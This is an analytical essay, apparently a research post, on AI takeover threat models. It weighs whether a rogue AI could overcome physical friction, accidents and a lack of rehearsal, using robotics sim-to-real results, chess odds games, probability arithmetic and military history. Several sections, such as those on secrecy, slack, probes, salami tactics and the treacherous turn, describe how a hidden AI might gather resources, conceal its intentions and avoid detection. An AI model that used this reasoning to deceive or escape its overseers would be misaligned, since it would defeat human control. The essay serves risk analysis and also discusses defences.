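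The rules of a game also define each player's goal. Outside games, an AI might know its own goal exactly, and could break it into smaller, measurable ones, such as acquiring more computers. But it would have to infer everyone else's goals, which might change once people felt threatened. The guarantee behind equilibrium play also holds only for two sides with completely opposed interests. Humanity consists of many groups, which an AI could set against one another, as the conquistadors did, but which could also unite against it in ways that its practice hadn't covered.

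An equal start is the one condition of these games that an AI can't get by thinking. Libratus and Ataraxos began each game with the same resources as their opponents, but a rogue AI might start far behind, like Stockfish playing without its queen. People could notice its attempts to catch up, unless they had already given it control of companies or weapons.

People would lack experience of such a conflict too, but they can practise openly. A government can rehearse shutting down a data centre, find that nobody knows who has the authority to order it, and fix the problem. An AI in hiding can rehearse in simulation, but it can't test the real government's response without risking discovery.

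## Physical accidents, delay and the gap between simulation and reality

A plan to build or move something can fail even when nobody opposes it, because materials and machines don't always behave as the planner expected. Robot engineers face this problem constantly. They train robots in simulation, where thousands can practise at once and none of them breaks, and then find that the robots do worse in the world. This loss of performance is the reality gap. In a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the loss as

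|J_sim − J_real|,

where J is the average score that the same controller earns in each setting. (They call this the performance gap, and keep "reality gap" for the differences that cause it.)

### What simulations get wrong

Simulations differ from reality partly because some of their numbers are wrong. A simulator needs values for friction, mass and air resistance, and engineers can measure some of these only roughly. Other values change with use, as gears wear and motors heat up. A battery's voltage also drops under load, so a robot that accelerates hard has less power than it had in simulation. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate, and many add simple random noise to sensor readings, although real errors depend on light, temperature and movement.

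People are harder to model than motors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent them as simple figures that move in fixed patterns, so a robot may learn to rely on behaviour that real people don't show.

A simulation also lacks whatever people know but have never written down. An experienced machinist may hear that a drill is about to break without being able to explain how the sound differs. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) notes that office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes for an AI to learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. An AI could learn a lot by filming skilled workers, but their employers would have to allow it.

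A controller may earn a high score by exploiting a simulator's mistakes, and more intelligence could make this problem worse, because a more thorough search will find more mistakes to exploit. A superintelligence would presumably distrust results that looked too good, but it would still have to find out which were false.

### Stopping a sliding box

Suppose a robot has to shove a box across a floor so that it stops on a mark. If the box leaves the robot's hand at speed v, it slides a distance of

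v²/(2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between box and floor. In the simulator, μ is 0.5, so a box moving at 2 metres per second stops after 41 cm. The real floor is smoother, with a μ of 0.35, and the box slides 58 cm.

One remedy is to randomise the simulation. The robot practises on floors with μ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, where the same shove sends the box between 29 and 68 cm, and learns to push in a way that works tolerably on all of them. Near the edge of a table, it would have to push very gently. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) warns that overly broad ranges make robots overcautious like this. Another remedy is to shove the real box once, measure the 58 cm and work out that μ is 0.35. The robot could also use feedback control, keeping its hand on the box and slowing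 it down as it nears the mark.

The last two remedies require contact with the real world. Randomising also requires it, though less directly, because somebody has to know that friction matters and roughly how much it varies. Aljalbout and colleagues' procedure for moving a robot out of simulation ends with testing the robot in the real setting, adjusting the simulator and training again.

Contact with the target system can be brief, however. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares ways to use a limited number of trial runs on that system. A few runs closed most of the gap, and training on the measured values then worked significantly better than randomising around them. This supports the pessimists, who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments. But the result applies to cases where measurements can determine the unknown values. It gives less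 reason to expect success when the simulator leaves out an important effect.

### Drones against champions

In April 2025, software from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) flew a drone that beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The race organisers built the drone. TU Delft notes that a University of Zürich drone had beaten champions earlier, but in a laboratory where the researchers controlled the track and the hardware. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Delft team trained its controllers in simulation while randomly varying the drone's physical properties, most of them by 40% or more.

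The drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14. But speed was not the only factor, since the results list no finishing time for any of the three champions when they raced the Delft drone, and none for the drone in the final.

Simulation predicted the drone's lap times well but its crashes poorly. Each controller succeeded in about 90% of simulated runs, but the one that won the main time trial crashed in two of its seven real flights. Hard turns and vibration exceeded the 16 g that its accelerometer could measure, and the false readings corrupted its position estimate. The team changed the software to replace impossible readings with predicted values, and all three flights with that correction succeeded. Three flights are weak evidence, because even a drone that crashed 63% of the time would have about a 5% chance of three successes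 in a row.

The camera's long cables also bent under hard acceleration and sometimes touched other parts. The resulting interference spoiled between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. The software coped surprisingly well, and once completed the course with half its pictures corrupted. But few engineers would think to simulate such a fault before seeing it happen.

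The controller was a tiny neural network with three layers of 64 neurons. Pessimists can take this as a sign that fast physical skill doesn't require much intelligence, so a superintelligence should acquire it easily, while optimists can answer that a far larger network would have had no more information about the cable.

Humans won the rematch in January 2026, against a different team's drone. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a best-of-nine final tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the team had trained its software to handle disturbances but discovered some problems only after real flights. Unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the camera, and the air behind another drone could disrupt the sensors. In a race among four AI drones the same day, only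 one finished.

### Driverless cars and rare situations

Driverless cars supply much more data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. City driving is a physical task among unpredictable strangers, and an AI already does it with much less friction than humans do.

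Yet in November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It had known about the problem for almost six months, since similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections.

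Nobody could have foreseen the freeway incidents from the 82% figure, because Waymo's estimate for human drivers leaves out freeways. Even on city streets, the average combines very different results. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A situation that a car seldom meets hardly affects the average, however badly the car handles it. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, so the freeway incidents don't show that people would have done better.

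Rare failures are also slow to find by testing. To be 95% confident that something goes wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Waymo can collect that kind of evidence because its cars repeat similar journeys every day. An AI trying to take power could do the same for routine work such as running a factory. But it would have no record of how its plans fared against a government that had just discovered them, and its average reliability in other situations would be a poor guide to how they would fare.

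### Freelance work on a computer

AI has improved faster on tasks that require only a computer. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

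Today's error rates may not last, since anyone who had relied on the 2.5% figure would have been badly wrong within 13 months. But the best agent still fell short on nearly three in five projects, and none of the projects requires lifting, repairing or transporting anything. Progress on the index is therefore stronger evidence that an AI could earn money and design machines than that it could build them.

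### Waiting for the world

Optimists argue that some delays would remain however good the designs became. Builders commonly wait 28 days to confirm that concrete has reached its intended strength, and a cargo ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific. Faster thinking would shorten neither wait. Narayanan and Kapoor add social delays. They expect AI's largest effects to be spread over decades because there are limits on how fast AI methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted. Waymo's progress fits this account fairly well, since its cars had reached freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas before the pause. But an AI that ran its own factories would face only the physical delays, because it would not have to wait for customers to trust it.

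Pessimists reply that an AI could save time by running experiments in parallel. A hundred machines running for 100 hours give 10,000 machine-hours of data in just over four days. This works well for failures that happen at random, but it can't reveal wear that starts only after a part has run for 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months without stopping. Engineers often speed up such tests with heat or heavier loads, but they then need a model to predict from the results how the part will behave in normal use, and the model may be wrong. Parallel trials also require more machines and are harder to hide.

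### How fast robots could build robots

Davidson and Hadshar argue that these delays would shrink as AI took over industry. At first, AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching and listening through their phones and advising them on each task. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly a factor of two would come from making average workers as productive as the best, a factor of three from better-run firms, and another factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

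Robots would then take over the manual work, including making more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that a doubling might take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour.

A thousandfold increase in the number of robots takes ten doublings, which would mean 60 years at the recent pace and ten at the faster one. It could take less time than that, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it started at the faster pace and doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three half a year each, the next three a quarter of a year each, and the last about six weeks, for a total of 5.4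 years. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling in the number of robots, the total would be two years, and if it doubled after every five, seven and a half.

They think robots, or much smaller machines, might eventually double in number in days or weeks. They cite fruit flies, which can already do so. This shows that such fast doubling is physically possible, but not that anyone could build a fly-sized machine able to reproduce a modern economy.

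Forethought, which published Davidson and Hadshar's note, has since released another estimate. It uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour cost nothing. The result is again about a year per doubling, even with heavy regulation. That is some support, but both estimates come from the same group, and nobody has yet seen an economy of this kind. Davidson and Hadshar call their own work a rough research note.

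Their account also supports the optimists' case. They expect industry to take off later than AI's thinking ability and to grow more slowly at first, because factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. They write that even after someone designed a perfect humanoid robot, it would take years to produce millions. So for a time, an AI might think far better than people but still depend on them for most physical work.

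### Depending on human hands

The danger during that period would depend on what the AI needed from people while they could still stop it. Its computers would need electricity, cooling and spare parts, nearly all of which people now provide. One rough measure of its dependence is how long the computers would keep running if every human stopped working for it. If they would run for only a few weeks, an open break with humanity would probably destroy the AI even if it won the first battles. If robots could run the power stations and chip factories, and repair one another, the AI might not need people at all.

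Steckler writes that an AI could produce its own weapons by building automated factories, taking over existing factories, or persuading people to do the manufacturing. Building factories would be slow, and taking over existing ones would work only if people had already automated them. Human manufacturers could begin sooner, but the AI would depend on the sort of unreliable helpers Elkus described.

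Pessimists expect people to remove this dependence themselves. Davidson and Hadshar think the incentives to automate industry will be huge, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and rival states would compete for the military benefits. The workers in their first stage would be doing their jobs, so an AI would not have to recruit them to a plot and could wait until the robots were in place. Optimists can point out that the AI would have to behave well for years while people inspected its work and could change or replace it. That protection depends on how good the inspections are, and it weakens if people come to rely on the AI to carry them out.

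Physical delay would affect people as well as the AI. While the AI depended on a few data centres, people could cut off their power much faster than anyone could build new ones. If automated factories and power stations had spread across many countries, people would lose that advantage. They might also need years to rebuild the industries they had once run without AI.

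## Accident-prone plans, and slack as a remedy

An AI that wanted its own factories and power stations would need a long and complicated plan to get them. Complicated undertakings sometimes fail even when no single fault is serious. The best-known theory of such failures grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

The trouble began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves shut. A relief valve opened correctly to let out pressure, but then stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The plant could have withstood any one of these faults, but nobody had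 planned for all of them together.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced such disasters to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as Perrow puts it in a passage quoted in Hidden Cove's *When accidents are normal*, so trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in a system with both properties. Extra alarms and safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can interact too. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

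Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* points out that Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. The difference matters because a takeover has to work only once. A plan with a 1% risk of a ruinous accident each month would have a 94% chance of getting through six months (0.99^6), but only a 30% chance of getting through ten years (0.99^120). Perrow's theory is therefore a much better argument against a slow takeover than against a quick one.

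Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have very few serious accidents for such dangerous work. They concluded that organisations can run hazardous technology safely if they train constantly, keep backups, encourage people to report mistakes, and learn from those mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this more hopeful view against the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls that the public had not known about.

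One of Sagan's cases is the crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Thule had a radar to detect Soviet missiles, and the bomber was a backup whose crew could report whether the base was still standing if the radar went silent. A fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have silenced the radar and the bomber at the same moment, much as a Soviet attack would have, so the backup had created a new way for a false alarm to start.

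Defenders of the hopeful view can answer that no accident has ever led to a nuclear war. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares that reasoning to the confidence of a turkey, which grows each day the farmer feeds it, until Thanksgiving. The comparison is fair, but close calls don't settle the matter either, because the safeguards may have worked each time. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both schools and finds Perrow's unnecessarily pessimistic about what good engineering can do.

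### What secrecy does to a plan

A secret bid for power would lack much of what makes aircraft carriers safe. A carrier's crew practises landings with the real ship and aircraft until few surprises are left. An AI in hiding couldn't hold a full rehearsal with the people it meant to overpower. No outside inspector would look for its mistakes. When something broke, it would have to repair the damage without asking for help or explaining why the repair was urgent.

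Secrecy also couples the parts of a plan more tightly. In an ordinary company, a failed payment in one office has little effect on a factory elsewhere, but in a plot it might lead an investigator to the factory. Two activities with no practical connection could therefore fail together.

Conspirators have long divided themselves into cells that know little about one another. This limits what one discovery can expose, but it also makes it harder to foresee how the cells' actions will interact. Two groups of copies might each rent a modest number of servers from the same company, unaware that their combined orders looked suspicious. A superintelligence could probably foresee many such clashes. But to rule them all out, some part of it would need to know about every cell, and discovering that part could expose them all.

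People's safeguards can also cause accidents. If an automatic shutdown kept interrupting hospitals by mistake, its operators might turn it off. But they could report the false alarms and redesign it.

### Twenty steps

Optimists often move from accidents to arithmetic. Steckler's case against a takeover rests on the "compounding unlikelihood" of everything it requires. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, and each has a 95% chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is

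0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 12% chance, and at 99% per step it has an 82% chance. Nobody can say in advance whether a step such as deceiving an auditor has a 95% or a 99% chance of success, yet that difference determines whether the plan is more likely to fail or to succeed.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to this way of reasoning. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5^6 is just under 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump did win the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes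 happen. The markets' figure is stronger evidence, because it shows how much people had learned about the last two stages from the first four.

Yudkowsky's most important point is that the chance of each step should assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose we don't know how capable an AI is. There is an even chance that it succeeds at 99% of steps and an even chance that it succeeds at 91%. Its average is 95%, as before, but its chance of completing all 20 steps is

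0.5 × 0.99^20 + 0.5 × 0.91^20 ≈ 0.48,

instead of 36%. An AI that has fooled its overseers ten times is probably the more capable kind, so its eleventh attempt is a safer bet than its first.

People also hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. A parcel, for example, goes through dozens of steps between the warehouse and the front door, and it usually arrives. But in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely split events into stages. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and every step is necessary.

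### Five attempts

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, also disagrees with the sceptics about whether every step is necessary. Sotala accepts that any one detailed story about an AI takeover is easy to criticise for its many details, but argues that there are many possible stories. An AI might escape, its owners might release it to make money, or it might stay officially confined while managers follow its advice because it has never been wrong. It might not even need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at a few dangerous things.

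Suppose an AI can make five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. All five fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

The word "independent" matters a great deal here. In a common-cause failure, one flaw defeats several attempts that seemed separate. All five plans might depend on the same false belief about how closely people are watching, for example, and identical copies are especially likely to share such a belief. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a flaw that dooms every attempt. To keep each attempt's overall chance at 30%, its chance when there is no flaw must be 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is then

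0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 0.58.

Further attempts hardly help, because the total can never exceed 60%.

The attempts may also have to come one after another, and a failure may lead people to shut the AI down. If each failure has an even chance of doing so, the AI has a 30% chance of winning on any attempt it makes and a 35% chance of failing but surviving to try again. Even without a shared flaw, five attempts then give only

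0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35^2 + 0.35^3 + 0.35^4) ≈ 0.46.

| Attempts | Independent | 40% chance of a shared flaw | Even chance of shutdown after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 46% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 46% |

With both problems at once, five attempts give about 40%, which is not much better than a single attempt.

Lists of routes can mislead as badly as lists of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes almost anything look likely, and that people often call a case disjunctive without estimating any probabilities. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If the true figure is 1% each, that chance is under 10%.

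Sotala's five routes are also ways in which some AI might cause a catastrophe, not five attempts by one AI, so they are more relevant to the danger from many AIs over many years than to the prospects of any one of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith, who models the danger as several conditions that must all hold, with Soares, who thinks any of several failures would be enough. Most real cases mix the two, because each route has its own steps, so the arithmetic can't settle the dispute. It is mainly useful for identifying the facts that would: how reliable each step is, whether the attempts share a flaw, and whether the AI survives a failure.

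### What slack buys

Slack is what lets a plan survive its failures. It can consist of spare time, money, equipment or alternatives. Return to the plan with 20 steps at 95%, and suppose the AI can afford a second, independent try at every step. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing the plan rises from 36% to

0.9975^20 ≈ 0.95.

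The AI is no smarter than before, and its first tries fail just as often, but it has enough in reserve that the failures don't matter.

But second tries are seldom fully independent of the first. If whatever spoiled the first try also spoils the second one half the time, each step fails 2.5% of the time and the whole plan succeeds only 60% of the time. A simpler plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, also works 60% of the time without any second tries.

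Loose coupling also helps, because it leaves room to absorb delays and failures. A factory with a month's supply of parts can keep running when a shipment arrives three weeks late, but one that receives its parts on the morning it needs them has to stop. A fallback option lets the planner abandon a failing route and still pursue the goal, and an actor that can wait does not have to start when conditions are bad. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had all three kinds of slack.

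But slack has drawbacks. Spare parts and second teams make a plan larger and so give its parts more ways to interact, as the bomber at Thule did. If an AI is hiding, they also give people more to find.

### Playing without a piece

Pessimists might reply that a superintelligence could replace slack with skill. Chess can test this directly, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In titotal's experiment, a club-level player beat Stockfish nine times out of ten when the engine started without its queen. With two bishops missing, each side won about half the games. When only a rook was missing, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed some 30 more to win one.

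The extra rook helped titotal less than its point value suggested. Two bishops are usually counted as six points and a rook as five, but a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra one, Stockfish had won back most of the rook's value. Human armies might likewise gain little from forces they could not use until a conflict was nearly over.

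Newer programs have shown that titotal's experiment understated what skill can do. Stockfish looks for the best move against an excellent opponent, and its developers never intended it to start a queen behind. A group of volunteers adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against fallible people. In 2025, a version playing without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's second-ranked player, 14–2 in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a further match in which the program gave up a rook and won 9.5–4.5. A match of even faster games, in which the program played without its queen, ended level.

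titotal had beaten Stockfish by trading pieces at every chance, and the new programs avoid such trades. As Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on them, explains, being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four. They keep the board crowded and confusing until the human makes a mistake. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), he writes that a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against a Leela without its queen.

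### Where skill stops

The Jerusalem event also tested how people do when they have time to think. Its players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela kept playing at blitz speed. In 31 games without a rook, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Most of its opponents were strong amateurs, well below grandmaster level. Kaufman estimates from the results that Leela without a rook played about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games. Under the standard formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent is expected to score about 97%. The comparison is rough, since the blitz opponents were far stronger, but it suggests that extra time helped the humans a great deal.

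They still had to play very well. Everyone who beat Leela when it played without a rook scored at least 97% on the accuracy measure of the website Lichess, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Extra material is worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. If officials would be beginners at a conflict with an AI, their larger resources might help them less than expected.

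The very best human players can still beat a chess engine that takes a large handicap. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the developers offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against a Leela that had given up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, eventually won by 20–14.

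Even a beginner can beat Leela if the handicap is large enough. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes playing Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader used much the same strategy as titotal and won after about nine games. Once only a few pieces were left, Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger, and Leela had little chance to use its greater skill.

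The developers also had an advantage that a rogue AI would lack. By December 2025 their programs had played over a million games against the public, and losing a game did them no harm. Leela's skill at playing from behind comes partly from that practice. A rogue AI would have to bid for power without such practice, against people who could take away more of its resources during the attempt.

### Where a weak AI would get slack

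An AI that starts out on other people's computers would have few resources of its own to fall back on. It might wait for a better opportunity, but a 1% risk of discovery each month would add up to about a 30% chance of discovery within three years. Developers also replace their leading models often, so an AI that waited might have to rely on a successor that did not share its aims.

Sotala adds that rivals make waiting more dangerous for an AI. If another AI might seize power first, acting early could be the best option, even with poor odds. The plan might then fail for the reasons optimists give and still kill a great many people.

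The safest way to gather slack may be to earn it openly. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes AIs making up a growing share of the economy, which gives people more reason to hand control to them. Such an AI would not need to hide its computers, staff or cash reserves, since any successful business has them. It could rehearse much of its work in public and call in engineers when something broke. It would need to hide only its intentions, so it would avoid most of the problems with secret plans.

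How long this would take depends mainly on how fast the AI's share of the economy could grow. If its resources doubled every year, the rate Davidson and Hadshar guess for robots, they would grow a thousandfold in ten years. If they doubled every three months, that would take two and a half years. A business run entirely on computers might manage the faster pace for a while, but one that needed factories, permits and customers' trust probably could not. If AI is adopted slowly, over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor forecast, people would have much longer to notice a problem.

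The resources would also belong to someone else. Owners could dismiss an AI manager or sell the company, and a court could freeze the company's accounts, so wealth earned this way provides slack only while people let the AI control it. Their power to take it back would weaken as they came to depend on the AI's work. A hospital that had dismissed the staff who scheduled surgery could not switch off the system that replaced them without cancelling operations. It could avoid this by keeping a few of those staff and practising working without the system one day a month.

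## Probing and committing in stages

An AI that isn't sure a plan would work can try to find out before committing. It can also commit in stages, deciding after each step whether to continue, change course or stop. People cope with a great deal of friction this way. But it works against an opponent only if the early steps don't reveal the later ones.

### What a probe is worth

Suppose a gamble gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 otherwise. Its expected value is

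0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so a sensible gambler would refuse it. Now suppose she can pay 1 for a probe that reveals the outcome in advance. She would then gamble only in the 60% of cases where she was going to win, and the expected value would be

0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

The odds and stakes are the same as before. The probe is valuable only because she can stay out if the news is bad.

A probe may also warn the opponent. If someone notices it with probability q, and being noticed costs 20 and ends the chance to gamble, the value becomes

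(1 − q) × 6 − 20q − 1 = 5 − 26q.

This reaches zero when q is 5/26, or about 19%. Above that, she does better to forget about the gamble.

The limit on q is lower under less generous assumptions. If the probe gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the limit is about 9.5%. If the probe is always right but being noticed means a loss of 100, the limit is just under 5%. An AI might also need many probes. If it makes ten, each with a 2% chance of being noticed, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be.

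Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about q. Pessimists expect a superintelligence to learn most of what it needs at almost no risk, while optimists think it could answer the most important questions only by doing something that people would notice.

### Rehearsals and the Dieppe raid

Armies often lose soldiers in gathering information. A patrol sent to find out whether the enemy is guarding a bridge may not come back, and even a successful patrol may show the enemy which bridge the attackers want.

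Rehearsals carry the same risk. In April 1944, German torpedo boats attacked ships practising for the landing on Utah Beach in Normandy, and killed about 750 Americans. The attack exposed faults that commanders still had time to fix, such as British and American ships using different radio frequencies. But ten of the missing officers knew secret details of the invasion, and commanders couldn't rule out that the Germans had captured one of these officers until searchers found all ten bodies.

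The best-known probe of the war to end in heavy losses was the raid on the French port of Dieppe on 19 August 1942. The Allies sent about 6,000 men, most of them Canadian, and planned to withdraw them the same day. Of nearly 5,000 Canadians, more than 900 died and almost 2,000 became prisoners.

The raid showed that attacking a defended port head-on would require far heavier bombardment, and that tanks could get stuck on a shingle beach. In 1944 the Allies landed on open beaches and brought artificial harbours with them. Lord Louis Mountbatten, whose headquarters had organised the raid, later argued that its lessons saved many lives in Normandy. Critics reply that competent planners could have worked out most of those lessons beforehand. A one-day raid also could not teach the Allies how to supply an army across a beach for weeks under counterattack, which was a large part of their task in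 Normandy.

The Germans learned from Dieppe too, though not all of it helped them. They captured a copy of the plan, and the raid seems to have strengthened their belief that an invasion would begin by capturing a port. They fortified the ports heavily, which did much less to stop an army that landed elsewhere.

### Taking a slice at a time

Some probes also achieve part of the goal. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling describes a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming. No single step seems worth a quarrel, and each time the parents do nothing, the child learns that the next step is probably safe. Strategists call this salami tactics because the gains come in thin slices.

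A related move is the fait accompli, in which one side quickly seizes something and leaves the other to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. The political scientist Dan Altman has found that, since the First World War, states have gained territory far more often this way than by threatening an opponent into giving it up. But the method fails if the opponent cares more about the loss than expected. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain had retaken them by mid-June.

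An AI could gain power gradually without planning to take over, since more computers or less supervision would be useful for many goals. People might also give it that power themselves. In an interview with Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places takeover scenarios on a spectrum, from those in which AIs seize nearly all their power to those in which people have already given them most of it. Carlsmith worries somewhat less about the second kind, partly because people often adopt technology slowly, but expects competition to push people towards handing over power.

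The usual defence against salami tactics is to decide in advance which step will bring a response. This is easier when the step is a soldier crossing a border than when it is granting one more useful permission to a program that has caused no trouble.

### Waiting for a better moment

The pessimists' strongest argument about q is that a patient AI might not have to do anything suspicious. An AI that helps run a company learns about the company's staff and machines by doing its job, and its owners want it to know these things.

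Bostrom called the danger of such a wait the "treacherous turn". The AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would stop it if it didn't, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour in the meantime is poor evidence of what it wants, since an honestly helpful AI would also behave well.

But ordinary work teaches the AI much more about some things than others. It could learn how its company's managers approve a purchase, but not how they would behave in an emergency that had never happened.

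### One critical try on each side

Pessimists often say that humanity gets only one critical try. Carlsmith told Patel that developers can't let an AI take over, see that it kills everyone, and then correct its training. They have to test it in other situations and hope that it behaves the same way when it has a real opportunity to take over. Staging an opportunity may not help, because an AI much more sophisticated than its testers might recognise it as fake. Patel was less worried. He compared AIs to children, who learn not to hit their siblings and generally don't grow up to shoot strangers.

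Optimists can use the same argument in their favour, since the AI can't rehearse a takeover on real governments either. Like the Allies after Dieppe, it might know a lot about the first day and little about the weeks that followed. If it failed, people could shut it down and prepare for the next AI.

People might survive many failed attempts by different AIs and learn from each, but one success could defeat them permanently. A superintelligence with a very large advantage might win even if it understood poorly how people would react, as strong armies have often beaten weak ones without a full rehearsal. The AI's lack of rehearsal helps people most when the two sides are otherwise fairly evenly matched.

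### How good the odds must be

Even an AI that wanted power might not try to seize it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for taking over with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

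In a later essay, Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to an employee thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her current life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how afraid she is of being caught.

The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Let V be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing on the way, F the value of failure, and S the value of its best alternative. If it simply maximises expected value, it will make the attempt when its chance of success is greater than

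(S − F)/(V − F).

| Value of success (V) | Value of failure (F) | Value of the alternative (S) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

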